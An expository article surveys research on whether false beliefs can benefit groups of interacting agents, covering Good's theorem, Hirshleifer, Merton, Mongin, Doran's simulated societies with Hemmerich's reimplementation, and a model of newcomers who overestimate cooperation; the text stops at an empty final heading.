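# Whether False Beliefs Can Benefit Groups of Interacting Agents

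## What counts as a beneficial false belief

A false belief can leave the person who holds it better off. A hiker who wrongly thinks a path is closed may avoid a rockfall by luck. A stronger claim is that groups of interacting people, simulated agents or AI systems sometimes do better, for a systematic reason, when some or all members believe something untrue. Economists, sociologists, philosophers and computer scientists have studied versions of this claim using mathematics, experiments and agent-based models, which are computer simulations in which many individual agents follow stated rules. Jim Doran, for example, simulated societies whose members shared false beliefs.

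Whether a case supports the claim depends heavily on what the false belief is compared with. A group may do better with a false belief than with no information, but worse than it would with the truth.

### Misbeliefs and inconsistent beliefs

A misbelief is a belief that is demonstrably false in the world or model in which the agent acts. In *The Evolution of Misbelief*, McKay and Dennett use the word for any belief "not correct in all particulars", and they define a belief as a functional state of an organism that endorses some state of affairs as actual. A policy of caution therefore does not count as a belief, because someone can handle every gun as if it were loaded without believing that it is.

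McKay and Dennett also separate misbeliefs that help in themselves from misbeliefs that merely accompany something helpful. They give the example of a car mirror that makes other vehicles look farther away than they are. The driver benefits from the wide field of view, and the distortion is only a side effect. It can be similarly unclear whether a false belief itself helps a group. A community that shares a myth may prosper because its members meet every week to recite it, and meeting to recite a true text might help them just as much. Sperber (2009), in *Culturally transmitted misbeliefs*, replied to McKay and Dennett that people get most of their misbeliefs from one another, and that few if any of these are evolutionary adaptations.

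A collective misbelief is a misbelief that many members of a group share. It can arise from sound reasoning. *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin, 2016) gives an example. An urn holds many black balls and a few white ones. Two people each draw a ball, put it back, and see only their own draw. Suppose both draw white. Each thinks the other probably drew black, so each judges it unlikely that the number of white balls drawn is even. The number is two, so both have judged the truth unlikely. If they exchanged judgements, each could work out what the other had drawn, and both would change their minds.

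Beliefs are inconsistent when they contradict each other. One agent may hold two beliefs that cannot both be true, or two agents may contradict each other, as when one trader is sure that a price will rise and another is sure that it will fall. If two agents contradict each other, at least one of them holds a misbelief, but the contradiction alone doesn't show which one. As the urn example shows, agents can also agree without their beliefs being true.

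### Free information for a lone decision-maker

A theorem supports the ordinary presumption that a single agent is better off knowing the truth. Suppose an agent must choose among several acts without knowing the state of the world. If it maximises expected utility, it weights the utility of each act's possible outcomes by its own probabilities for them, and picks the act with the highest sum. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that looking at free evidence before choosing never lowers such an agent's expected utility, and raises it if the evidence might change the choice. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, identifies an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson as forerunners.

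The proof, which Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, sets out, is short. Write P(e, s) for the probability that the evidence turns out to be e and the state of the world is s, and U(a, s) for the utility of act a in state s. Choosing at once is worth

max over a of Σₑ Σₛ P(e, s) U(a, s),

and looking first is worth

Σₑ max over a of Σₛ P(e, s) U(a, s).

The two expressions differ only in the order of the first two operations. An agent that looks first can pick the best act for each possible result, while an agent that chooses immediately must pick one act for all of them. A sum of maxima is never smaller than the maximum of the sums.

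Ahmed and Salow illustrate Good's theorem in *Don't Look Now* with a one-dollar bet, at even odds, on the horse Red Rum. Suppose a tipster forecasts a win half the time, and the horse wins in 80% of the cases with a favourable forecast and 30% of the others. The horse then wins 55% of the time overall, so betting without the tip earns 10 cents on average. A bettor who listens first, and bets only after a favourable forecast, averages 60 cents per bet but bets only half the time, so the average gain is 30 cents. The tip may still mislead on the day, because the theorem concerns what the bettor can expect beforehand.

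The theorem holds only if looking does not change the state of the world or the available acts, and the agent is certain that it will update its beliefs properly and then choose the best act. Skyrms illustrates how looking can change the state of the world with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and checks it by striking it, which uses it up.

Ahmed and Salow doubt the theorem even where looking disturbs nothing. They imagine a clock hand on an unmarked dial with sixty positions, which a viewer can place only to within one position on either side. If the hand points at 52, a viewer who glances at it can narrow its position to 51, 52 or 53. Two of these are odd, so the viewer should think "odd" more likely, although 52 is even. The same kind of error occurs wherever the hand points. A viewer who can bet 60 cents on odd or even, in a bet that pays a dollar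 if it wins, will look and then buy the losing bet. The case requires that people can receive evidence without knowing exactly what it is, which philosophers dispute.

In Good's set-up, beliefs also serve only to guide choices. A forum post, *In Defence of False Beliefs*, separates a belief's value for making decisions from the happiness that comes directly from holding it, and uses two invented characters to argue that a comforting false belief can be worth having. A commenter objected that one could just as easily imagine a miserable believer and a happy sceptic.

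### What changes when others respond

When news reaches a whole group, its members change how they act toward one another. One of Good's conditions then fails, because learning has altered the situation in which the agent must act. The standard demonstration is Hirshleifer's *The Private and Social Value of Information* (1971). People in the model own corn today and claims to corn tomorrow, some valid only in state a and others only in state b. In the numerical example, everyone has 100 units today and claims to 200 in state a and 80 in state b, and everyone assigns probability 0.6 to state a. With logarithmic utility, each person's expected utility is 9.537.

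If one person secretly learns which state will occur, he can sell his worthless claims at the old prices and buy useful ones. The prospect of doing so raises his expected utility from 9.537 to 10.210. If everyone learns the same thing, prices adjust at once and nobody can find a buyer for worthless claims, so expected utility stays at 9.537 and the community gains nothing from the information.

Public information can do harm when people own different things. Suppose two farmers think states a and b are equally likely. One will harvest 100 units in state a and nothing in state b, and the other will harvest nothing in state a and 100 units in state b. If they trade before learning the state, they swap half their claims and each has 50 units for certain. If the state is announced before they trade, one farmer's claims become worthless and no swap takes place, so before the announcement each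 faces an even chance of 100 units or nothing. A risk-averse farmer prefers the certain 50. Hirshleifer concluded that a community of such people would pay a knowledgeable outsider to keep quiet until they had traded.

He notes that the announcement no longer does this damage once people have traded to the positions they want. He also notes that in an economy with production, early news helps people invest for the state that will actually occur, and this gain must be weighed against the added risk. His traders are uncertain but hold no false belief, and their probabilities may be sound. The result therefore shows that a group can lose by learning the truth, which is a weaker claim than that it can gain by believing a falsehood.

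### A game with ten players

A small game shows that a belief can be beneficial because it is false. In a public goods game, each player can pay to produce a benefit that all players share. Suppose ten players decide simultaneously whether to pay 1. If at least six pay, all ten receive 3, whether or not they paid. If fewer than six pay, nobody receives anything and the payers lose their money.

A player's material payoff is what the player actually receives, after costs. The perceived payoff is what the player thinks an action will bring, and players base their choices on it. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each player, in which no player could gain by changing only their own choice. In games with several equilibria, players face a coordination problem. Each player's best choice depends on what the others do, so they need some way to arrive at the same equilibrium, preferably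 a good one.

In this game, a payment makes a difference only if exactly five others pay. It then raises the player's payoff from 0 to 2. With fewer than five other payers, the money is wasted, and with six or more, the player would receive 3 anyway.

| What the players believe | Is it true? | Payers | Payoff to each payer | Payoff to each non-payer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each expects nobody else to pay | Yes | 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
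| Each expects exactly five others to pay | No, nine others pay | 10 | 2 | – | 20 |
| Six expect five other payers, four expect six | Yes | 6 | 2 | 3 | 24 |

The first and third rows are Nash equilibria. The second is not, because any one of the ten payers could stop paying and receive 3 instead of 2. The players keep paying because they correctly believe that paying brings 2 but wrongly believe that keeping the money brings 0. Their error concerns only the action they don't take, so their payouts never contradict it. To discover the mistake, a player would have to learn how many others paid.

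All ten players express their belief in the same words, that five others will pay, but their beliefs cannot all be true. Each payer counts as one of the "others" for nine players, so the true number of other payers, summed over all ten players, must be a multiple of nine. The players' expectations sum to fifty, which is not a multiple of nine.

The false belief leaves the group 20 units better off than in the first row but 4 units worse off than in the third, because four people pay unnecessarily. Which comparison is right depends on whether the players could reach the third row without the false belief. They would have to agree on one of the 210 ways to pick six payers out of ten, and everyone would rather be among the four who pay nothing. A rota or a leader could decide who pays.

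Suppose nothing distinguishes the players, so all must follow the same rule, such as paying with some fixed probability. Whatever that probability is, the chance that exactly five of the nine others pay is at most about 0.26. Paying therefore adds at most 3 × 0.26, or 0.78, to a player's expected payoff, but costs 1. So with true beliefs, the only equilibrium in which all ten follow the same rule is the one in which nobody pays, and the fair comparison for such players is 20 against 0.

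The effect of the truth also depends on how the players learn it. If all ten learn at once that nine others are paying, each decides to stop. The total falls from 20 to 0, and the announcement becomes false. If they instead learn one at a time how many others are currently paying, the first four stop. The remaining six each learn that exactly five others are still paying, so they continue, and the total rises to 24.

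Not every false belief helps. A player might expect anywhere from zero to nine others to pay, but paying is worthwhile only if the player expects exactly five to do so. Optimism about others, which mathematical models treat in more general forms, does not help here by itself, because a player who expects all nine others to pay keeps the money.

### Whose benefit

The gain from a misbelief may go to the believer, to the group or to outsiders, and one of these can gain without the others. If only one of the ten players expects five others to pay, and the rest expect nobody to, that player loses 1 and nobody gains. If nine players hold the false belief and the tenth holds a true one, the tenth receives 3 and the total rises to 21. The misbelief benefits the group only when enough members share it, and each member would gain more by being the only one who doesn't.

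*The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948) describes how a group's belief affected outsiders. White trade unionists in the United States regarded Black workers as strikebreakers and shut them out of their unions. The exclusion left thousands of Black workers without other work after the First World War, and many took jobs with employers whose workers were on strike. The unionists then cited this as proof that they had been right. Strikebreaking by Black workers all but disappeared in industries where unions later admitted them.

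Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" for this pattern, in which an initially false belief changes behaviour in a way that makes the belief true. His main example is a sound bank in 1932 that fails because depositors hear a rumour that it is insolvent and rush to withdraw their money. The same mechanism could also help. If depositors wrongly believe that a shaky bank is sound, they leave their savings in it, which may allow it to survive a bad month.

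*Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (Biggs, 2011) uses a stricter definition. The belief must cause the behaviour that makes it true, and at least some of the people involved must mistake the order of events, thinking that their belief merely reported a fact. Driving on the left in Britain fails the second requirement, since drivers know that they keep left because everyone else does. It is a convention that solves a coordination problem, and it doesn't require anyone to hold a false belief. Similarly, if the players in the ten-player game understand it, they know that their expectation that nobody will pay is true because they all hold it.

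Biggs also proposes a counterfactual test of whether the outcome would change if only the belief changed. He applies it to Merton's claim that white Americans denied Black children good schools because they thought the children less able. Biggs suspects that this belief rationalised hatred and fear, in which case correcting it would have done little to improve the schools. Any supposed benefit of a false belief has to pass the same test.

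The belief that exactly five others will pay is the opposite type, which Merton calls the "suicidal prophecy". When all ten act on it, nine others pay, so the belief is false. Group members can check a self-fulfilling belief and still hold it, because it has become true by then. A belief that stays false helps the group only as long as its members do not find out that it is false, or do not act on what they find.

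### Agreement on conflicting grounds

Sometimes a whole group expects to gain from a plan because its members disagree about the facts. Hirshleifer gives the example of a horse race that costs 100 dollars to run and brings society 5 dollars' worth of knowledge about which horse is fastest. An owner who is sure his horse will win expects to make 90 dollars by betting on it, which is too little to pay for the race alone. Two such owners expect to make 180 dollars between them, so both agree to share the cost and run the race. Society as a whole, including the owners, ends up 95 dollars worse off.

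Mongin uses the term spurious unanimity for this kind of agreement, in which people prefer the same option for conflicting reasons. He is criticizing the Pareto principle, the rule in welfare economics that society should prefer whatever all its members prefer. He imagines a poor country deciding whether to accept a bridge to a rich neighbour. One camp wants the bridge because it expects foreign goods and people to sweep away a way of life it considers backward. The other camp treasures that way of life and wants the bridge because it expects only a little extra traffic. *Philippe Mongin*, a retrospective article on his work, gives the starker case of two sides that agree to go to war because each is confident of winning.

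A numerical example shows the difference between perceived and material payoffs. Ann thinks an event is 80% likely, and Bob thinks it is 20% likely. Under the first plan, Ann gets what she wants if the event happens, and Bob gets what he wants if it doesn't. The second plan does the reverse. Each expects an 80% chance of getting what they want under the first plan and a 20% chance under the second, so both choose the first. If getting what they want counts as 1, their perceived payoffs under the first plan add up to 1.6, but their material payoffs will add up to 1 under either plan because exactly one of them will get what they want.

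Mongin assumes throughout that everyone involved is rational, and he does not require anyone to be certain of a falsehood. He also does not conclude that the bridge is a mistake. An observer who knows only the people's preferences and the reasons for them has conflicting considerations and no basis for judging the bridge either way. The bridge may benefit the country, but the vote for it is no evidence that it will.

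## Doran's simulated societies with shared false beliefs

The players in the ten-player game start with their false belief. Doran (1998), in *Simulating Collective Misbelief*, studied how such beliefs could arise by accident, spread through a simulated population and change its size. Doran, a computer scientist at the University of Essex, claimed that the beliefs of interacting agents are typically partial, often wrong and often inconsistent, and that this may not harm the system as a whole. He supported the claim with two sets of experiments, one in which agents believe in other agents that do not exist and one in which they mistake a source of food for a friend.

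Doran's interest came partly from anthropology. Roy Rappaport had argued that human intelligence gets in the way of cooperation, because people who choose rationally can easily see and follow alternatives of their own. On this view, a society needs a religious belief system to enforce its conventions. Among the Tsembaga of New Guinea, for example, the fear that breaking a ritual truce would anger dead ancestors helped keep the peace. *Artificial Societies and Cognitive Archaeology* (Doran 1996) presented an early account of the food experiments as a partial test of Rappaport's hypothesis.

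### How the agents store and share beliefs

An agent in these simulations is a small program that repeatedly takes in information about its surroundings and chooses an action by fixed if-then rules. It also has a memory that lasts from one time unit to the next. Doran counts an agent as believing something if an observer can decode it from this memory and the memory's contents change in ways that fit what the agent perceives and does. He considers only descriptive beliefs, such as where another agent is, and ignores degrees of confidence. He calls a belief collective only if the great majority of agents hold it.

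An agent acts on both its rules and its memory, so a change in its beliefs can alter its behaviour even if its rules stay the same. The experimenter can see the whole simulated world and identify misbeliefs by comparing each agent's memory with it. Some beliefs are hard to check this way. For example, an agent might believe that there are two types of agent, those it should attack and those it should leave alone, and Doran asks how anyone could assess whether that is correct.

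Errors arise because agents have access to only part of their world and perceive, communicate and generalise imperfectly. Errors spread when neighbouring agents align their beliefs without regard to the truth. Doran therefore expects collective misbelief to be normal. He distinguishes three types of error. An agent makes an attribute error if it is wrong about a property of something real, an existence error if it believes in something that does not exist, and a category error if it takes a real thing for the wrong kind of thing.

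*Modelling collective belief and misbelief* (Doran, 1994) reports an earlier simulation of attribute errors in a society simple enough for a full mathematical description. The agents lived on a line and came to hold inaccurate beliefs about their own positions. In some circumstances these errors helped individual agents survive, and the average population rose. The 1998 experiments used a more complex program, SCENARIO-3, and have no simple mathematical description.

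### Believing in agents that do not exist

The first set of experiments takes place on a square with sides of length 1, on which the program scatters agents and food resources at random. The resources do not move. Agents lose energy over time and regain it by harvesting a resource, which then needs time to renew. An agent dies if its energy runs out or as soon as it enters the "fatal zone", a circle of radius 0.25 in the middle of the square that covers about a fifth of the area. In each time unit, every agent has a small chance of producing a copy of itself at a neighbouring point.

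An agent first harvests any resource at its location and then makes a small random move. It may also move toward a resource, choosing the nearest one that it believes no other agent is closer to. This rule prevents wasted journeys, since a closer agent would get there first. The agents know the true locations of all resources and other agents. Doran mentions no way for them to know about the fatal zone.

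Each agent also begins with false beliefs in a few randomly placed "pseudo-agents", different for every agent. When it chooses where to go, it treats pseudo-agents like real ones. A parent usually passes these beliefs on to its offspring, with possible random changes when energy is low. The experimenter can also make agents copy one another, in which case each agent in turn replaces its beliefs about pseudo-agents with its nearest neighbour's in each time unit.

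An invented example shows how such a belief can save an agent's life. Suppose an agent stands at (0.5, 0.9), and the nearest food is at (0.5, 0.6), inside the fatal zone. If no other agent is closer to the food, the agent heads for it and dies. But if it believes that a pseudo-agent is at (0.5, 0.5), closer to the food, it leaves that food to the pseudo-agent and looks elsewhere. The pseudo-agent never moves, so the agent keeps avoiding the food for as long as the belief lasts. If the pseudo-agent is instead next to food outside the zone, the belief only makes the agent miss a safe meal.

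Agents that happen to believe in pseudo-agents inside the fatal zone tend to live longer, so they have more time to pass these beliefs on to offspring and neighbours. Doran found that the population entered semi-stable states in which most agents believed in the same few pseudo-agents there. In these states, the population was about 50% larger than in control trials. He does not describe the control trials or report the numbers of agents and resources, how many trials he ran or how much the results varied.

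The experiment tests only part of Doran's general claim. The agents begin with conflicting beliefs about who exists, but the gain appears once most of them agree. The result is therefore evidence about a shared false belief and doesn't show whether a society can tolerate conflicting beliefs among its agents.

### Mistaking food for a friend

In the second set of experiments, an agent may kill another agent it meets and take its energy. An agent may also come to regard an agent it meets as a friend, with a probability that the experimenter sets. If agent X regards agent Y as a friend, X tells Y where resources are whenever Y is within range, and X never tries to kill Y. Friendship can be one-sided. The most important rule is that X will not try to kill Y if both regard some third agent Z as a friend, even if X does not regard Y as one.

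Agents occasionally mistake a resource for another agent. Doran calls this supposed agent a "resource agent". The agent that makes the mistake may count it as a friend and send it messages, which have no effect. Other agents can pick up the same belief through communication, and offspring can inherit it. A cult, in this model, is a set of agents that all believe in the same resource agent, the "cult head", and regard it as their friend. Cult members never try to kill each other because they have this friend in common.

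Even a very low rate of such mistakes regularly produced large and lasting cults. Other things being equal, there was much less killing, and the average population over time was larger. Doran gives no figures for either change and no number of trials, but he describes one typical trial. At time 251, agent 248 mistook resource 11 for a friendly agent. By time 268, agent 248 was dead and only three agents were alive, one of which held the belief. That agent's descendants formed a cult that typically had about 30 members and lasted for hundreds of time units. Inheritance therefore probably spread the belief more than conversion did in this trial.

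The same ancestor also counted as a friend a dead agent that had lived for only one time unit, and at first there was a cult around that agent too. Doran had not anticipated that dead agents could be cult heads. They are less effective in that role than resources, because living agents keep seeing a resource and so refresh their memory of it. This cult had forgotten its dead friend by time 287. Doran concluded that a cult needs above all a head that is effectively immortal, and that cults are more likely when the agents themselves have short lives and short memories.

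The incentives differ from those in the ten-player game, where the only player who knows the truth gains the most. An agent that does not believe in the cult head may attack the members, but they may also attack it, because the rule about common friends protects only believers.

### How much of the benefit the rules supply

Doran notes that peace within a cult follows immediately from the definition of friendship. An agent would gain energy by killing a fellow member, but the program never allows it to try. The Tsembaga could break a truce, but fear of their ancestors gave them a reason not to. Because simulated cult members cannot kill each other, the experiment does not show that belief in an imaginary friend can restrain anyone who would gain by violence.

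The design of the first experiment also favours false beliefs. The agents live around a deadly area that they cannot recognise, and their beliefs can differ only about agents that do not exist. Any belief that keeps them out of the area will therefore help, and only false beliefs can do this.

The rules do not settle in advance whether such beliefs will spread, how long they will last or how much difference they will make. Doran had stressed in 1996 that social patterns in a simulation should emerge from lower-level processes, and that the experimenter should not impose them directly. He called it a serious misconception that an experimenter can obtain any behaviour by adjusting parameters, because a model's structural assumptions have their own consequences, which may be far from obvious. The cult around a dead agent is a small example of such a consequence. He also accepted that a simulation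 can teach something about real societies only if its lower-level processes are broadly realistic.

Agents could get the same protection from a true belief as from the pseudo-agents. If they knew that the central circle was fatal and had a rule against entering fatal places, they would stay out of all of it, including any part with no pseudo-agent nearby, and would never pass up safe food because of an imaginary rival. Doran did not test agents like these. If his control agents simply lacked pseudo-agents, the 50% gain is an improvement on ignorance and does not show how the misbelief compares with the truth. The same applies to his example of a group that wrongly believes a stream is holy and takes no water from it. The belief protects them if the stream is contaminated, but so would knowing about the contamination, which would also let them drink once the water was clean.

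In the cult experiments, the rule about common friends applies whether or not the friend is real, so two agents with a living friend in common spare each other as reliably as two cult members do. Resources make better cult heads than agents do only because resources don't die. A real agent that never died would work equally well, and so would a rule that agents with the same badge leave each other alone.

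In another of Doran's examples of a useful misbelief, the robots in a laboratory all wrongly believe that they cannot pass an oncoming robot on the right, and they get around more easily as a result. They would get around just as easily if each correctly believed that all the others keep to one side. British drivers have this kind of correct belief about each other in Biggs's example of a convention.

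Dow's later model, described in *Is Religion an Evolutionary Adaptation?* (2008), also depended on a rule that he had built in. Its simulated agents inherit a capacity to learn two kinds of communication. Messages about the real world help the receiver survive, while messages about an unreal world contain no useful information and may be distracting. An optional rule makes agents more likely to communicate with those who talk most about the unreal world. Dow based this rule on theories in which costly religious behaviour is a sign of trustworthiness. He did not think it particularly important at first, but it turned out to be an important factor in whether natural selection favoured talk of the unreal.

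### Hemmerich's reimplementation

Hemmerich (2012) rebuilt both experiments in NetLogo, a programming environment for agent-based models, for the bachelor thesis *Implementation of the Model "Simulating Collective Misbelief" into a NetLogo environment* at the University of Koblenz-Landau. He introduces the topic by comparing useful misbeliefs with placebos, but his evidence comes entirely from the simulations.

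Doran's description left many details open, so Hemmerich had to fill them in. He used a grid of 33 by 33 fields, a starting population of 100 agents and ten pseudo-agents per agent. He also added rules, such as that a parent shares its energy with its offspring and that an agent goes all the way to its chosen resource in a single time step if it has enough energy.

Doran first looked for settings that produced a stable population. He varied the number of resources, how quickly they renewed, how much energy a harvest yielded and how often agents reproduced. He ran each of the 108 combinations once for 1,000 time steps, always with ten pseudo-agents per agent.

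| Population after 1,000 steps | Share of the 108 settings |
|---|---|
| 0 | 73% |
| 1–100 | 11% |
| 101–160 | 6% |
| 161–260 | 2% |
| More than 260 | 8% |

The population died out in nearly three quarters of the settings even with pseudo-agents. Doran had warned that his results were not easy to obtain and that different settings often led to very different outcomes. Hemmerich continued with one setting from the 101–160 group, after repeating it 50 times to check that the population was stable.

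Doran then varied the number of pseudo-agents per agent. In a first test, with ten runs for each number, the population seemed to grow as the number rose to 15. He next ran a larger test of eight numbers between 0 and 40, with 40 runs for each. This time the 50% gain did not appear and he found no statistically significant effect, so he attributed the earlier pattern to chance.

Hemmerich concluded that he had disproved the hypothesis for his settings, but his test doesn't support so strong a conclusion. He checked whether the populations lay within 1.96 standard deviations of the average. That range describes how much single runs vary. An average over 40 runs varies only about a sixth as much, so the test could miss a modest effect. However, he also reports that the populations differed little in size, which is evidence against an effect as large as the one in the original.

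More importantly, the misbelief in Hemmerich's simulation may never have become collective. After 1,000 steps, he found about ten locations where 20% to 30% of the population believed in a pseudo-agent. In Doran's original simulation, most agents shared the same pseudo-agents, and these were in the fatal zone. Hemmerich varied how many pseudo-agents each agent believed in, but he does not report how many were in the zone, even though Doran's explanation depends on their location. His movement rule may also have made the zone less dangerous, since an agent that reaches its target in one step can presumably cross the zone without landing in it. His result shows that the benefit is fragile, because a reasonable reading of the published rules failed to reproduce it, but not that the original finding was an error.

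The cult experiment came closer to the original. Hemmerich ran 486 combinations of settings, which now included how readily agents made friends and how far they could see. He then chose one that gave a stable population above the starting level and ran it 40 times. The population fell from 100 to about 85 within the first 30 steps, when agents had few friends and often attacked each other. It then rose to about 150. When he prevented agents from making friends, attacks increased and the population settled at around 60. He took this to confirm that misbelief can benefit a population.

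Hemmerich's comparison doesn't isolate misbelief, however, because his agents could befriend both resources and one another, and the control runs removed both kinds of friendship. Befriending another agent involves no false belief, but it also prevents attacks. A proper test would compare agents that can befriend only each other with agents that can also befriend resources, and Hemmerich reports no such test. False friendship even had a drawback in his version, because agents stopped harvesting resources they regarded as friends. He also chose the setting because the population did well there with friendship switched on, so the difference may be smaller in other settings.

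He did confirm that agents can keep dead friends on their lists. After 1,000 steps, 36% of the agents on the friend lists were dead. He thought an agent was unlikely to become a cult head after its death, because others could no longer meet it and add it to their lists. In the version he analysed most closely, offspring also began with only themselves and their parent on their lists, so they could not inherit a cult as they do in the original.

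The bibliographic index IDEAS lists five works that cite *Simulating Collective Misbelief*, including Dow's. None of their titles suggests a replication. The list is incomplete, since it leaves out Hemmerich's thesis.

### From simulated cults to ideologies

Doran suggested that his results help to explain human ideologies. Social scientists use "ideology" to mean both a system of beliefs that enables and justifies a group's actions and false beliefs that help one group dominate another. Neither experiment includes domination, and Doran left the study of beliefs that favour some agents over others to future work. He had pointed out in 1996 that the cult heads have no power and that the members do not attribute any to them. The model also omits religious experience, which Rappaport considered central.

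Doran acknowledges that many social scientists reject a sharp distinction between belief and misbelief in human societies. He can draw the distinction in his simulations because he created the world the beliefs are about.

His agents also have no way of discovering their mistakes. Real agents move around while pseudo-agents stay still, so an agent that remembered where the others had been a moment earlier could work out which ones were imaginary. Hemmerich proposes adding this kind of learning to the model. In the first experiment, agents that recognized the pseudo-agents as imaginary but learned nothing about the fatal zone could die, because they would start going there for food. The effect of correcting a useful misbelief therefore depends on whether the agents also learn the fact that made it useful.

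Doran asked whether the disadvantages of collective misbelief tend to outweigh the benefits in more realistic scenarios. He also admitted that his experiments do not properly separate how a belief system arises from how well it works, and that real belief systems surely have other origins than the random processes in his program. In a closer model of the Tsembaga truces, agents could profit from killing fellow believers, and only the expected anger of the dead would stop them.

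## Mathematical models of false beliefs about how much others cooperate

*False beliefs can bootstrap cooperative communities through social norms* (Morsky and Akçay, 2021) describes a mathematical model in which a false belief can turn an uncooperative community into a cooperative one, even though people, unlike Doran's agents, find out that the belief is false. Newcomers overestimate how many members cooperate. The effect depends on how quickly they learn the truth compared with how quickly members who know it leave. *Biased perceptions explain collective action deadlocks and suggest new mechanisms to prompt cooperation* (Santos, Levin and Vasconcelos, 2021) models people who never stop misjudging each other. Some of these misjudgements help a population to cooperate, and others hinder it.

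### Conditional cooperation

A conditional cooperator is someone who cooperates only if they believe that enough others do. In Morsky and Akçay's model, people play a public goods game and care about both their material payoff and a social norm. They feel a "warm glow" when they follow the norm and guilt when they don't, and these feelings depend on how much cooperation they perceive. The more they perceive, the more attractive cooperating becomes, so optimism cannot backfire here as it could in the ten-player game.

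In *Co-evolution of behaviour and beliefs in social dilemmas*, Gavrilets, Tverskoi and colleagues (2024) estimated how much expectations about others influence real people's decisions. They analysed four experiments in China and Spain, in which participants in groups of six made one decision a day for 28 or 35 days and reported what they expected the others to do. People's own view of the right action tended to influence their decisions most and material payoff influenced them least, with expectations about others in between.

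Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022) take the opposing view in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games*. If players mainly learn from their own payoffs that contributing costs them money, exaggerating how much others contribute will do less to keep them contributing.

Conditional cooperators will not start cooperating if nobody else is. In laboratory games, even cooperation that starts high tends to decline, because some players are selfish or only partly match what others give.

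Morsky and Akçay represent both problems with a single curve, F(p). Each person has a threshold and cooperates when the share of members cooperating reaches it. F(p) is the share of people who cooperate when they believe that a share p of the community does. If everyone knows the true level of cooperation, it changes at the rate F(p) − p, so it rises when F(p) is above p, falls when it is below p, and stays constant when the two are equal.

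Suppose the thresholds follow a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.2. If 40% of members cooperate, only about 31% have thresholds that low, so cooperation falls. If 60% cooperate, about 69% are willing to, so cooperation rises. Cooperation settles at 0.7% if it starts below 50% and at 99.3% if it starts above. Morsky and Akçay call this case the coordination dilemma.

With a mean of 0.7 and the same variance, people are harder to persuade. Even if 99% of members cooperate, only about 93% are willing to, so cooperation declines from any high level until it has almost disappeared. In this case, called the cooperation dilemma, a community whose members all know the truth cannot keep cooperation high.

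### Software that overstated sharing

The main example is file-sharing software, which depends on users who offer files as well as download them. The example draws on a 2003 law review article by Strahilevitz, who used the term "charismatic code" for technology that gets people to cooperate by appealing to their social instincts. One such program, Morpheus, displayed the total numbers of users and files. The totals suggested that the typical user shared a great deal, but most shared relatively little.

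The University of Pennsylvania's *Obscuring the truth can promote cooperation*, an article about the research, reports that some companies falsely claimed that all their users were sharing, while others displayed the average number of files per user. Even an accurate average can mislead. If ten users share 500 files each and ninety share none, the average is 50, and a newcomer may wrongly conclude that most people share about 50 files.

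Another network, Gnutella, introduced a feature that let users share only with people who offered at least a certain number of files. The feature rewarded sharing, but it also revealed that many people did not share. According to Strahilevitz, it did not clearly increase cooperation and may have reduced it. Morsky and Akçay regard this as consistent with their model. The evidence is weak, though, because the feature also kept newcomers with nothing to offer from downloading, which could have reduced cooperation regardless of what users believed about how much others shared.

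The same mechanism can spread harmful behaviour. Students often overestimate how much their peers drink, partly because very drunk people are easy to notice, and drink more as a result. Campus programmes that publicised the true, lower figures reduced binge drinking, so correcting the false belief benefited the group.

### Joining, learning and leaving

Morsky and Akçay divide the population into four classes. Susceptible outsiders might join the community. Naive insiders have joined and overestimate how much others cooperate, while savvy insiders know the true level of cooperation. Discouraged outsiders have left and will not return for a while.

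Susceptible outsiders join when they meet members, so a larger community recruits faster. In the model, every newcomer believes that 99.3% of members cooperate, the high level that could sustain itself in the coordination dilemma. Naive members become savvy at a rate proportional to the gap between this belief and the true level, because a larger exaggeration is easier to notice. Savvy members leave at a rate proportional to the same gap, because a larger gap disappoints them more. Discouraged outsiders gradually become susceptible again.

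If the community reaches a steady state with some people still outside, the number of members who learn the truth in a given period must equal the number of savvy members who leave. Write y for the savvy share of the members, ℓ for the learning rate and ω for the leaving rate, each measured per unit of the gap. The gap then cancels, and the condition is ℓ(1 − y) = ωy. If r is the leaving rate divided by the learning rate, then

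y = 1/(1 + r).

When members learn more slowly, or leave sooner after learning, r is larger and more members are naive.

Savvy members know the average level of cooperation among all members, including the naive ones. In the coordination dilemma, 99.3% of naive members cooperate. The share p of savvy members who cooperate must therefore satisfy

p = F(yp + (1 − y) × 0.993).

I calculated the solutions in the table for thresholds with mean 0.5 and variance 0.04. The last column gives the tipping point, the share of savvy members who must already be cooperating for cooperation to rise toward 99.3%, if the mix of naive and savvy members stays fixed.

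| Leaving rate ÷ learning rate (r) | Savvy share of members | Savvy members who cooperate, low equilibrium | All members who cooperate, low equilibrium | Tipping point for savvy members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no naive members) | 100% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 50% |
| 0.10 | 91% | 2.7% | 11.5% | 39% |
| 0.20 | 83% | 12.3% | 26.8% | 20% |
| 0.25 | 80% | None | None | None |

At r = 0.20, one member in six is naive. Nearly all naive members cooperate, which alone raises the overall level of cooperation by almost 17 percentage points. This increase meets the thresholds of some savvy members, whose cooperation then meets the thresholds of others. The process stops when 12.3% of savvy members cooperate, because too few members have thresholds just above the level reached.

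At r = 0.25, cooperation keeps spreading until 99.3% of savvy members cooperate. Suppose that none of them cooperates at first. The naive fifth of the community produces an overall cooperation level of about 20%, which is enough to persuade 6.6% of savvy members to cooperate. This raises the overall level, so the share of savvy members willing to cooperate rises to 10.7%, then 14.0%, then 17.2%, and so on.

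As r increases, the low equilibrium rises and the tipping point falls until they meet at about r = 0.204 and both disappear, a change mathematicians call a bifurcation. Between r = 0.20 and r = 0.25, the savvy share differs by only three percentage points, but overall cooperation differs by more than 70.

Learning only has to be slow relative to leaving. In this example, a community that begins with little cooperation stays trapped there if the learning rate is more than about five times the leaving rate, and escapes if it is lower. The high equilibrium exists at every value of r, even when such a community does not reach it.

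Morsky and Akçay found that the community escapes at a lower r when people's thresholds vary more, because more people then cooperate almost unconditionally. They assume that a person's threshold doesn't affect whether they leave. If people left because of their material payoffs instead, cooperators would have more reason to leave, since they bear the costs. Departures would then reduce cooperation among those who stayed, and the benefit of easy exit could disappear.

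### When the belief cannot come true

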